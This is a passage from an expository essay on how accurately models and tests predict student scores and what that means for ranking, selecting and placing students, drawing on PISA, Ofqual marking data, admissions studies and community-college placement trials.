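Suppose the residual SD is 75 points for 90 percent of students and 126 points for the other 10 percent, perhaps because the questionnaire suits that group badly. The residual SD for everyone together is still about 82 points. An interval of ±160 points still covers 95 percent of all students, but it covers 97 percent of the larger group and only 80 percent of the smaller one. Covering 95 percent of each group would require an interval of about ±147 points for the larger group and ±247 points for the smaller.

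A school system can calibrate separately for each group it knows about if the group has enough students. It can't do so for every combination of characteristics, because most combinations would contain only a handful of students. Quantile regression helps by letting the interval's width vary with the inputs, but after the conformal step the guarantee still holds only for the population as a whole.

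### Error in the test itself

The actual score, treated so far as the truth, also contains error. If a student took many equivalent versions of a test, the scores would differ slightly, and psychologists call the average of those scores the student's true score. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

The typical gap between an observed score and a true score is the standard error of measurement:

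$$\text{standard error of measurement} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

For a test with a reliability of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 100 points, the standard error of measurement is about 32 points, so an observed score lies within about 62 points of the true score 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for a prediction from a model with an R² of one third is more than two and a half times as wide.

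Reliability also limits how high R² can go. Even a model that knew every student's true score would miss the observed scores by the measurement error, so with a reliability of 0.9 its R² would be 0.9. (An input can get around this limit if it carries information about the error itself. Liu and Dai's question about effort on the test may do so, since a student who didn't try that day would score below their usual level.)

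This makes it possible to divide up the variance that a model leaves unexplained. For an R² of one third and a reliability of 0.9, the total of 10,000 splits like this:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the model | 3,333 | 33% |
| Error in the test | 1,000 | 10% |
| Real differences that the model cannot see | 5,667 | 57% |

About 85 percent of the unexplained variance therefore comes from real differences between students. A better test would hardly help the model, because its interval would still be about ±148 points even when measured against true scores. If the test's reliability were 0.7, test error would make up 45 percent of the unexplained variance, so attributing the model's error to the test is more reasonable when the test is less reliable.

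The model's inputs contain measurement error too. Zhang (2024), in *The Effect of Feature Reliability on the Generalization of Machine Learning Models*, examined 25 questionnaire scales, with reliabilities from 0.45 to 0.92, that 1,730 students in Shanghai had answered for PISA 2012. Zhang trained some models on the 13 more reliable scales and others on the 12 less reliable ones, and made a similar comparison with data from a programming course. In most cases, models that used the less reliable scales lost more accuracy when they were applied to students outside the training data. The difference was larger for complex models such as random forests than for a simple linear one. The two sets of scales also measured different things, so reliability may not be the only cause.

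A highly reliable score can still leave out useful information about a student. *Do Test Scores Misrepresent Test Results?* (Bruhn, Gilraine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.31 billion answers to individual test questions by nearly 5 million students in Texas. Rankings of students by total score and by single questions had an average correlation of only 0.75, and chance variation in the answers didn't fully explain the differences. Individual answers also helped to predict outcomes such as graduation and college attendance among students with the same total score. Some of the variation that a reliability calculation treats as noise therefore reflects real differences in what students are good at.

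### Why a PISA score is not a student's score

PISA doesn't produce scores suitable for reporting to individual students. To cover a wide range of mathematics in limited time, it gives each student only some of the questions. Statisticians then work out a range of proficiency that fits the student's answers and background. In 2018 they drew ten random values, called plausible values, from that range.

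The draws are designed to vary across thousands of students as much as real proficiency does, and to have the same relationship with students' backgrounds. They therefore work well for estimating a country's average or the gap between rich and poor students. But a school could not defend using them to make a decision about one student. Two draws for the same student can be far apart, and two students with identical test answers can get different values because their parents have different levels of education.

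Liu and Dai used only the first of each student's ten values. This shouldn't raise or lower R² much, since each set of draws has about the right spread, but it leaves out one source of uncertainty, because another draw would have given slightly different results. Researchers usually repeat the whole analysis with each value and average the results. Averaging each student's ten values first would make R² too high, because the averages vary less than real proficiency.

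The study acknowledges the added uncertainty but suggests that testing on held-out students eased the concern. Such testing can reveal whether a model has fitted chance patterns, but it doesn't measure how much R² would change with a different draw. This uncertainty is probably too small to change the main finding that most of the variance stays unexplained, but it could affect comparisons between nearly tied models, such as the random forest and CatBoost in several countries.

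Because PISA's plausible values reproduce the link between background and real proficiency, an R² calculated from them should be close to the R² for real proficiency. An unlucky set of questions therefore probably accounts for less of the unexplained variance in PISA than it would in an ordinary test.

### How reliable a high-stakes exam is

Grades from high-stakes exams are less exact than they appear. In England, most students take GCSE exams at 16, and many take A levels at 18 to get into university. Ofqual, the exam regulator, collects data on how consistently examiners mark these papers.

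*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) used 16.4 million marks from summer 2017. Nearly all came from a routine check in which exam boards give examiners some answers that senior examiners have already marked, mixed in with their other work so that they don't know which ones these are. The researchers compared each examiner's mark with the "definitive" mark given by the senior examiners and added up the differences across all the questions in a qualification. They then calculated how often these differences would move a student across a grade boundary.

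The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Mathematics questions usually have one right answer, while two experienced examiners can reasonably disagree about an essay. A small disagreement can also change the grade when the boundaries are only a few marks apart, and students close to a boundary are most at risk.

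Dennis Sherwood, a critic of the system, compares a 0.5 probability of receiving the definitive grade to a coin toss. He also objects that Ofqual has published these figures for 14 subjects "just once". In reply to a parliamentary question in 2025, Ofqual said that marking is generally good and comparable with other systems. Both positions can be true, because in the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, examiners agreed on the exact mark for between 46 and 75 percent of answers to six-mark questions, and the English results were similar.

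The figures overstate marking error because they count any departure from the senior examiners' mark as an error, even when another mark would have been legitimate. They also leave out sources of error other than marking, such as a bad night's sleep or an unfamiliar topic, which can change a student's grade even when the marking is perfect.

Exam errors are usually small, however. In every qualification, students had a probability above 0.95 of receiving either the definitive grade or one next to it. PISA's levels aren't exam grades, but they allow a rough comparison between test error and prediction error. A test with a reliability of 0.9 would put a student whose true score is 500 in the right level 63 percent of the time and within one level 99 percent of the time. When a model with an R² of one third predicts 500, the student's actual score is in the predicted level 29 percent of the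 time and within one level 74 percent of the time.

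## What goes wrong when predictions rank or select students

A model with an R² of one third puts two randomly chosen students in the right order about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If a school uses the predictions to pick the top tenth of its students, about 37 percent of those it picks will actually score in the top tenth.

Both figures depend on predicted and actual scores being jointly normal, the same assumption used earlier to convert R² into accuracy. The correlation ρ here is 0.58. The examples again use an average score of 500 and an SD of 100, so the predictions have an SD of 58 points and the errors an SD of 82.

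### Putting two students in order

For a random pair of students, the chance that the one with the higher prediction also has the higher score is:

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

When ρ is 0.577, its arcsine is 0.615 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.196, and adding 0.5 gives a 69.6 percent chance that the predictions put two students in the right order. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, credits the formula to a 1994 article by Dunlap. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives an equivalent result for Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is about 0.39 here.

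The formula follows from a geometric argument. When each difference is divided by its SD, the difference between the two students' actual scores equals ρ times the difference between their predictions, plus a remainder that is independent of the predictions. If the remainder is also divided by its SD and plotted against the difference in predictions, the pairs of students form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The pairs in the wrong order fill two opposite wedges of this cloud, each with an angle of arccos ρ, or 54.7 degrees. Together the wedges take up 109.5 of the 360 degrees, so they contain 30 percent of the pairs.

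This formula also gives the share of students a model puts on the correct side of the average. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) explain in *Common language effect size for correlations* that the two probabilities are equal whenever the correlation is positive.

The 70 percent is an average over all pairs, including many with very different predictions. When the predictions are $d$ points apart, the chance depends on how $d$ compares with the combined error of two students, which has an SD of 82 × √2, or 115 points:

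$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{115}\right)$$

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of SDs from its centre.

| Gap between the two predictions | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% |
| 10 points | 53% |
| 20 points | 57% |
| 50 points | 67% |
| 100 points | 81% |
| 190 points | 95% |

Only about 2 percent of random pairs have predictions at least 190 points apart.

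Selection depends on comparisons between students whose predictions are closest together. If 1,000 students apply for 100 places, the cut-off falls at a prediction of about 574 points, where there are about three students per point. The last student admitted and the first one rejected are therefore about a third of a point apart, and the chance that the admitted student would score higher is 50.1 percent. Among students with predictions less than 10 points from the cut-off, about 27 are admitted and about 34 are rejected. If one student is taken from each of these groups, the admitted student would score higher about 53 percent of the time.

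### Finding the top tenth or the bottom fifth

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a formula for how much of a target group a selection finds. They had in mind public agencies looking for the people in greatest need, such as those likely to stay unemployed for a long time:

$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\ \Phi^{-1}(\beta);\ \rho\right)}{\beta}$$

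- β is the share of people in the target group, such as 0.2 for the bottom fifth of scorers.
- α is the share that the agency or school selects, starting with the lowest predictions.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For 0.2 it gives −0.84, because a fifth of the curve lies more than 0.84 SDs below the average.
- Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both positions, one for the prediction and one for the actual score, when the two have correlation ρ.
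- V is the share of the target group that the selection finds.

The bell curve is symmetric, so the formula works equally well for students at the top.

For the top tenth, α and β are both 0.1 and both positions are −1.28. With ρ at 0.577, Φ₂ is 0.0372, and dividing by 0.1 gives 37 percent. For the bottom fifth, Φ₂ is 0.0962, and dividing by 0.2 gives 48 percent. Both results agree with tables that Taylor and Russell calculated for employers in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939). For the top tenth, the tables give 36 percent at a correlation of 0.55 and 39 percent at 0.60. For a fifth, they give 47 and 50 percent at the same correlations.

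For 1,000 students, the results are:

| | Selecting the top tenth | Selecting the bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Selected and in the target group | 37 | 96 |
| Selected but not in the target group | 63 | 104 |
| In the target group but missed | 63 | 104 |
| Correctly left out | 837 | 696 |

The school selects as many students as the target group contains, so each student selected by mistake takes the place of one who belonged there, and the two kinds of mistake are equal in number. The model is much better than chance, since random selection would find, on average, 10 of the top 100 and 40 of the bottom 200. The students selected for the top 100 also score well above average as a group.

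Accuracy again makes the selection look better than it is. Selecting the predicted top tenth classifies about 87 percent of the 1,000 students correctly, but selecting a tenth at random would classify about 82 percent correctly.

Some of the mistakes are large. Of the 100 students with the highest predictions, about 12 would score below the average for all 1,000. A student who scores 700 is in the top 2 or 3 percent but has only a 44 percent chance of being among those 100, because the average prediction for such students is 567, below the cut-off of 574.

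### How slowly the mistakes disappear

The table repeats these calculations for other values of R².

| R² | Random pairs in the right order | Top 100 students found | Top 100 students missed | Bottom 200 students found | Bottom 200 students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 90 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 22 | 78 | 68 | 132 |
| 0.33 | 70% | 37 | 63 | 96 | 104 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 47 | 53 | 114 | 86 |
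| 0.70 | 82% | 60 | 40 | 136 | 64 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 77 | 23 | 164 | 36 |

A school that selected students using predictions with an R² of 0.7, about what Sonkhanani and colleagues achieved with grades from the previous semester, would still miss 40 of the top 100 students. With an R² of 0.9, higher than any credible result for test scores or grades described so far, it would miss 23.

Raising a model's R² from 0 to 0.1 finds 12 more of the top 100. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.5 is a larger improvement but finds only 10 more. Going from 0.9 to a perfect model finds the remaining 23. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove more generally that when a programme selects as many people as it is looking for, small improvements in R² help most if the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most models of test scores are between these extremes.

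### Checking the calculation against real selections

The joint-normal model can be tested on peer review, where the correlation is almost the same. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions, in 2014 and 2021. The committees' average scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.59. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, used the model to calculate what share of the papers accepted by one committee the other would reject. The model gave 48.1 percent for 2014 and about 49 percent for 2021. The actual figures were 49.5 and 50.6 percent. Arbuzov considers this a weak test, partly because the 2014 correlation is uncertain enough for the calculated figure to be anywhere from 44 to 52 percent.

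Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their formula on data about German jobseekers, where it fit less closely. They predicted how long each person would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15, and tried to identify the 15 percent with the longest spells. With these values, the formula implies that an office screening a tenth of jobseekers would find 23 percent of the target group, and one screening a quarter would find 47 percent. With the real model, the offices would have found 28 and 56 percent. The formula underestimated both shares, probably because the outcome was a number of days, capped at two years, and did not follow a bell curve. Test scores usually come closer to a bell curve, except on exams that many students find very easy or very hard. The counts for 1,000 students are therefore approximate.

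### How uncertain a rank is

A rank looks exact even when the score behind it is imprecise. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate a range for a rank, using the 2018 PISA mathematics results for 37 countries. The method compares one country with each of the others and adjusts for the number of comparisons. If six countries are clearly ahead of it and 14 are clearly behind, its rank could be anywhere from seventh to 23rd.

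Those are the limits for the United Kingdom, which ranked 13th. Twelve countries could plausibly have been in the top five. PISA estimates each country's average from a large sample of students, typically with a standard error of 2 or 3 points, but the averages of many countries in the middle of the table differ by less than that.

The error around one student's prediction is far larger. Among 1,000 students, the 95 percent interval for a student with a predicted score of 500 runs from about 55th to 945th place. For the student predicted to rank 100th, at the cut-off for the top tenth, it runs from about 10th to 805th.

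These ranges again assume a bell curve. *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the conformal method to ranks, so that it works with any ranking model. The method starts with a group whose order is already known. When new cases are added, each member's rank in the combined list depends on how many of them fall below that member. This number is unknown, but the probability of each possible rank can be calculated exactly if both groups come from the same population. The method uses these probabilities to find how large an error the range has to allow for.

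In one test on the solubility of chemicals, a newer method's 90 percent ranges covered an average of 58 percent of all possible ranks, compared with 72.5 percent for an earlier method. The earlier method's ranges were wider than necessary, but the newer ones were still wide because the model's ranking was not accurate enough for narrower ranges.

### Why broad bands only partly help

Sorting students into a few bands, such as an upper and a lower half, removes the many arbitrary distinctions between neighbours in a ranking and places more students correctly. Gardner and Neufeld (2013), in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, calculated the chances of matching placements for a correlation of 0.50, which they describe as typical of the link between IQ and school grades. On average, a person has a 17 percent chance of being in the same tenth on both measures.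 Someone in the upper half on one measure has a 67 percent chance of being in the upper half on the other.

That still leaves a third of people in the wrong half. Even at a correlation of 0.90, the figure is 14 percent.

Most of the remaining mistakes are near the boundary. With an R² of one third, a student predicted to score 505 goes into the upper half but has a 48 percent chance of scoring below average. For a student predicted to score 600, the chance is 11 percent. A school could place the clear cases automatically and review the others, but it could be 95 percent sure of the right half only when a prediction is at least 134 points from the average, which is true for about 2 percent of students.

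Bands can also make each mistake more serious. An error of a few points moves a student only a few places in a long ranking, but it can change what the student is taught if the lower half gets a different curriculum. Bands do least harm when students on either side of a boundary are treated similarly or can easily move between bands.

### Why the model misses exceptional students from low-scoring backgrounds

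Selection is more likely to miss some of the best students than others. Suppose half of students come from backgrounds where the average score is 530, and half from backgrounds where it is 470. The model uses each student's background and some other information, and its overall R² is still one third. One student from each half goes on to score 700.

The first student's score is 170 points above the average for students of the same background, and the second's is 230 points above. In this example, the model's other information captures about 27 percent of the difference between a student's score and that average. The average prediction is about 575 for students like the first and 531 for students like the second. With the cut-off for the top tenth at about 575, the first student has a 51 percent chance of selection and the second has 15 percent, although their scores are identical.

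If the model used only students' backgrounds, it would predict 470 for every student in the second group, and a school that filled its places from the highest predictions would select none of them. The predictions could be correct on average for both groups, but they would be less accurate for students whose scores were further from the usual score for their background.

Two groups with the same average score can also fare differently. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models a college that has less precise information about one group, for instance because it doesn't know their schools or the teachers who write their references. In the model, the college can correct for a group's marks being too low on average, but it generally can't correct for their being less informative. Predictions shrink further toward the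 group's average when they are based on less information. If both groups average 500, but R² is 0.45 for one and 0.20 for the other, students who score 700 get average predictions of 590 and 540.

*Grade expectations* (Wyness, Macmillan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in English exam results. Its machine-learning models, which predicted A-level grades from earlier results, underpredicted the grades of high-achieving pupils from state schools. *Predicting A-level grades accurately 'near-impossible task'* (Vinter, 2020) reports figures from an earlier version of the work, which covered 238,898 pupils. The models correctly predicted the best three grades of one pupil in four. Among high achievers, predictions were too low by two or more grades for 23 percent of pupils at comprehensives, which are non-selective state schools, and for 11 percent at grammar and private schools.

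Wyness and colleagues suggest that the underpredicted pupils' results change more between the two sets of exams. That may be true, but shrinkage would produce some of the gap even if their progress were no more erratic. High achievers at comprehensives probably had lower earlier grades, on average, than those at selective schools, so a model would predict lower results for them.

The remedy is information about the individual student, such as a test of what the student can do. Garg and colleagues find that a test can help most with applicants the college otherwise knows little about, but that requiring one also keeps some of them from applying. They cite Hyman's estimate that for every ten poor American students who score as college-ready on a college entrance test, another five would do so if they took one but never do.

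## The case for selecting on imperfect predictions

If a school picks its predicted top tenth with a model that explains a third of the variance, the students it picks will score on average about 100 points (1.0 SD) above the mean. If it knew the scores in advance, that would rise to 175 points. The model gives the school 58 percent of the possible gain, even though 63 of every 100 students it picks are not in the actual top tenth. Universities have long selected students with tests that predict later grades no better than this, so anyone who rejects the model for its low R² has to explain why those tests are acceptable.

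### How well admission tests predict grades

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, analysed 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy at a selective American university. They predicted grades in the first-semester economics and statistics courses from earlier grades, the strength of the applicant's previous university and the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admissions. The predictions explained 35 percent of the variance with the GRE and 18 percent without it. (These figures are squared correlations, so R² as defined here could be lower.)

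Both figures include a correction for restricted range. A university has later grades only for students who enrolled, and those students are more alike than its applicants because it rejected many of the weaker ones. This makes any predictor look less accurate. If a prediction explains a third of the variance in later grades among all applicants, and a university admits the fifth with the highest predictions, the same prediction explains only about 10 percent of the variance among the students it admits.

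The effect is usually smaller in practice, because universities also weigh other things. Here the figure was 28 percent before correction and 35 percent after. The corrected figure is more relevant to selection, since the university chooses among applicants, but it is less certain, because only 2,159 of the applicants enrolled and the researchers had to estimate what grades the others would have earned.

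Results for undergraduates depend heavily on the college. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) examined several of the most selective American colleges. Scores on the SAT or ACT, the two main admission tests, explained 19 percent of the variation in first-year grades, with no correction for restricted range, and high-school grades explained less. Among students from similar backgrounds, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year grades 0.43 points higher on a four-point scale than those who scored 1200.

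*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (Joyce, Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse at a large urban system. There, a rise of one standard deviation in high-school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as the same rise in SAT scores. One likely reason for the difference is that most applicants to elite colleges have excellent school grades, so grades do little to distinguish them. A national study of more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges by the College Board, which owns the SAT, found that the test predicted college performance about as well as school grades did, and that the two together predicted it best.

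Admission tests therefore predict college grades about as well as the PISA models predict mathematics scores. The comparison is rough because college grades also depend on which courses students choose and who marks their work.

### Why the average gain follows the correlation

In 1946 the psychologist Hubert Brogden showed that the gain from selecting on a prediction, as a share of the gain from perfect selection, equals the correlation ρ and not R². For bell-shaped scores, the gain over random selection is:

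$$\text{average gain} = \rho \times \text{SD} \times \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of students the school selects, $z$ is the cut-off in SDs above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The fraction gives how far above the mean the top share $p$ of a bell curve is on average, in SDs. For the top tenth, it is 0.1755 ÷ 0.1, or about 1.75. With an SD of 100 and a correlation of 0.577, the gain is 101 points.

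The correlation enters the formula because of shrinkage. Students whose predictions are two SDs above the average prediction have actual scores that average only 2ρ SDs above the mean, or 1.15 SDs in this case. The same proportion applies at every distance from the average, so the selected group's lead is ρ times what perfect predictions would have given, whether the school selects a tenth of its students or half.

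| R² | Correlation | Average score of the predicted top tenth | Share of the possible gain | Reduction in one student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 555 | 32% | 5% |
| 0.33 | 0.58 | 601 | 58% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 624 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 647 | 84% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 666 | 95% | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 675 | 100% | 100% |

A model with an R² of 0.1 is almost useless for predicting one student's score, but a school that uses it to select students gets nearly a third of the gain that perfect predictions would give. The gain is an average over everyone the school admits, so most of the individual errors cancel.

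Taylor and Russell made a similar argument to employers in 1939, using the share of hires who turn out well instead of the average. Suppose half of all applicants would do the job satisfactorily, and an employer hires the top-scoring 30 percent on a test. If the test has a correlation of 0.50 with job performance, 74 percent of those hired will be satisfactory. Psychologists at the time usually judged a test by how much it reduced the error in predicting one person's performance. This test reduces that error by only 13 percent.

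Their tables also show that selection achieves little when a school admits most applicants or when nearly everyone would succeed anyway. If a school counts any above-average score as a success, using a model with an R² of one third raises the success rate from 50 to 88 percent when the school admits a tenth of applicants, but only to 54 percent when it admits nine-tenths.

The same mathematics weakens the case for pursuing more accuracy. In Gaebler and colleagues' simulations, adding the GRE nearly doubled R², but the average grade among the fifth of applicants with the highest predictions rose only from 3.58 to 3.63. The models with and without the GRE led to the same decision for 87 percent of applicants, and most of the others were close to the cut-off, where applicants were similar. When the researchers also used language models to extract details from transcripts, references, résumés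 and essays, the benefit of the GRE fell to 0.03 grade points.

### Trials of algorithmic course placement

Two randomised trials have tested predictions in real decisions about students. American community colleges admit almost everyone, but many require students who do badly on a placement test to take remedial courses before college-level mathematics or English. Students pay for these courses, which don't count towards a degree. The Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness, a partnership between Columbia University's Community College Research Center and the non-profit MDRC, tested whether colleges could place students better by combining several measures.

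The first trial followed nearly 13,000 students who entered seven colleges in New York State in 2016 and 2017 (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*). The colleges placed about half of them, chosen at random, by test score alone and the rest with an algorithm. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) describes the algorithm. For each college and subject, the researchers fit a linear model to earlier students' records to predict the chance of earning at least a C in the first college-level course. Its inputs included placement-test scores, high-school grades and years since leaving school. Staff at each college then chose the lowest predicted chance that would qualify a student for the course.

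The predictions were weak. Placement scores typically explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who passed English and about 10 percent in mathematics. High-school grades usually added another 10 percentage points in each subject. But the algorithm predicted better than the test alone. Students classified as ready only by the algorithm had pass rates at least 10 percentage points higher than those classified as ready only by the test.

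The algorithm placed 80 percent of students in college-level English, compared with 46 percent under the test, and 44 percent in college-level mathematics, compared with 37 percent. In the first term, students placed by the algorithm were 7 percentage points more likely to pass college-level English and 2 points more likely to pass mathematics at that level. Neither the students nor their teachers knew which method had placed them. *Who Should Take College-Level Courses* (2021), a US government review by the What Works Clearinghouse, found that the trial met the clearinghouse's evidence standards without reservations. Kopko and colleagues found that completion rates in English were still higher after nine terms, but the gain in mathematics completion had faded after the first.

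The second trial, at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, used simpler rules. A student qualified for a college-level course by meeting the cutoff on any one of several measures, such as school grades or a motivation questionnaire, so the new system could move students into a higher course but never a lower one.

Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill (2024), in *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, combined the two trials, with 29,999 students followed for nine semesters. The old and new systems agreed on 68 percent of English placements and 81 percent of mathematics placements. The effects on the others depended on the direction of the change:

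| Students affected | Completed the college-level course under the test | Change under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up in English | 37.1% | +7.6 points |
| Moved up in mathematics | 24.6% | +8.1 points |
| Moved down in English | 37.2% | −7.0 points |
| Moved down in mathematics | 30.3% | −3.4 points (not statistically significant) |

Students who moved up also earned about two more college credits. They were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to earn a qualification or transfer to a four-year college, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all 29,999 students, the new systems had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes.

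Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the benefits came from giving more students access to college-level courses rather than from better prediction. If better sorting were the cause, students who moved down to remedial courses should also have benefited, because the algorithm had correctly identified them as less likely to pass. Instead, the remedial courses seem to have held them back.

A student with a 45 percent chance of passing college English may still be better off trying it than spending a semester on remedial work, because the chance of passing a course doesn't measure the benefit of taking it. Bergman and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate which placement would earn each student more credits. Placing students on that basis would have sent 90 percent of them to college-level mathematics and 94 percent to college-level English.

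Brogden's result supports selection only when places are scarce and the school wants the highest average score. A community college can often open another section of a course, in which case it may not need to select students at all.

The trials also showed that a model trained only on previously selected students can predict poorly for a wider group. The historical data contained only students whom the old test had allowed into college-level courses. At one college, the two placement methods together let Bergman and colleagues observe nearly the full range of students, so they could compare a model trained only on students whom the test would have admitted with one trained on the others as well. In English, the first model's average squared error on held-out students was 0.39, worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every student a 50 percent chance of passing. The second model's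 error was 0.23. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate.

The trials compared weak predictions with a single placement test. The algorithm's main advantage over the test was that it also used students' own school grades. The trials provide no evidence for selecting students by their parents' education or the number of books at home.

### Evidence about the student or about similar students

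Under Brogden's formula, a test and a background model with the same correlation are equally good. One objection is that a test records what a student did, while a background model infers the student's score from what similar students did.

Philosophers have debated a similar distinction in law. L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) gives the example of a rodeo watched by 1,000 people, only 499 of whom paid to get in. Any given spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong for a court to hold one liable on the attendance figures alone. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that such evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to what the person did. The figures would be the same whether or not that person had paid, but a witness who saw the person climb the fence saw it because it happened.

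David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) proposed a related test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the facts had been different. A mathematics exam score usually meets this test, because a student who had learned less mathematics would probably have scored lower. Parents' education does not meet it, because it would have been the same however much the student had learned. Enoch and colleagues link the distinction to incentives. If a court relies on attendance figures to decide whether a spectator paid, the spectator gains nothing by paying. Similarly, a student selected on family background gains nothing by studying.

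Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends generalisation, arguing that supposedly individual evidence also depends on it. An admissions test score, for example, is direct evidence of what an applicant could do on the day. But a university that uses the score to forecast grades is relying on how earlier applicants with similar scores went on to perform, so it is also judging the applicant partly by other people's results.

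The weight this reply deserves depends on the purpose of the decision. An exam grade certifies a student's own work, so even a very accurate forecast cannot replace it without changing what the grade means. University admission is partly a forecast and partly a reward for past work. For the forecasting part, tests and models are both imperfect predictors and differ only in degree.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, a school can select partly on students' backgrounds and still treat them as individuals, as long as it also uses the other relevant information it has, such as their marks. Benjamin Eidelson asks for more in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), arguing that a decision-maker should give reasonable weight to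 how people have shaped their own lives through their choices. A model based only on family background gives no weight to those choices. School marks reflect at least some of them, as do answers to some of the PISA questions, such as those about time spent studying.

### Who bears the errors

A school benefits on average from selecting students this way, but the errors fall on individual students. This is true of every method of filling scarce places, and a less accurate method would usually produce more errors. A student who would score in the top tenth has, on average, a 37 percent chance of being selected by a model with an R² of one third, compared with 10 percent in a lottery.

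The model raises the school's average but harms some students. An exceptional student from a low-scoring group would have a one in ten chance of selection in a lottery but could have none with a model that uses only family background.

Errors also differ in whether students can do anything about them. A student who has a bad day can often retake the test. If the test has a reliability of 0.9, averaging two sittings cuts the typical measurement error from 32 points to 22. Running a background model again gives the same prediction, so its typical error stays at 82 points. Students also cannot change background factors such as their parents' education. If several schools use the same model, all of them may reject the same students.

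Retaking the test is harder for poorer students because fees and preparation cost money. Friedman and colleagues checked whether such advantages inflate wealthier students' scores at elite colleges. If they did, wealthier students should have earned lower college grades than poorer students with the same scores. They didn't, and if anything, students from less advantaged schools did slightly worse than their scores predicted. The study covered only students who enrolled at those colleges, so it cannot show how many others never took the test.

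Some questionnaire answers can change, such as those about the number of books at home or effort on the test. Students who answered the PISA questionnaire had little reason to exaggerate either one. If a university used those answers for selection, applicants would have a strong reason to exaggerate, and the model would probably lose accuracy.

### What a school would use instead

A school that gives up an imperfect model still needs another way to choose students, and one obvious alternative is teacher judgement. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller combined 75 studies in *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement* (2012) and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and students' achievement. By Brogden's formula, selecting on those judgements would give 63 percent of the possible gain, slightly more than a model with an R² of one third would give.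 However, teachers in different schools may apply different standards, which matters when students from many schools compete for the same places.

British universities make most offers before applicants have taken their A levels, using grades predicted by teachers. In *Predicted Grades* (2016), Gill Wyness found that these predictions matched the best three results for only 16 percent of applicants and were too high for 75 percent. The machine-learning models that Wyness and colleagues later tested were right for about one pupil in four, although the two studies covered different pupils.

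The 16 percent figure understates how useful teachers' predictions are for selection. Teachers have a reason to predict high grades, because a higher prediction can help a student get an offer. If they all added one grade, every prediction could be wrong while the ranking of students stayed the same. The unfairness arises when teachers are more generous to some students than to others. Wyness found that, among high achievers, teachers underpredicted the results of 24 percent of applicants from low-income backgrounds and 20 percent of those from high-income backgrounds.

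Another alternative is to let admissions officers choose. Gaebler and colleagues built a score from 4 to 20 that combined academic promise with qualities such as leadership and public service, using the programme's own weights. The applicants the programme admitted averaged 14.9. A model would have selected a group averaging 15.5 without GRE scores and 15.7 with them. But the researchers estimated the scores with their own models, so the comparison favours a method designed to maximise them. The officers may also have noticed qualities that the score leaves out.

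Making tests optional does not remove the need for judgement either. In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found that reporting scores made high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college 2.4 times as likely to be admitted. Elite colleges read scores in light of an applicant's background, so a score that is ordinary among all applicants can be impressive for someone from a disadvantaged school. Students who don't realise this may withhold a score that would have helped them.

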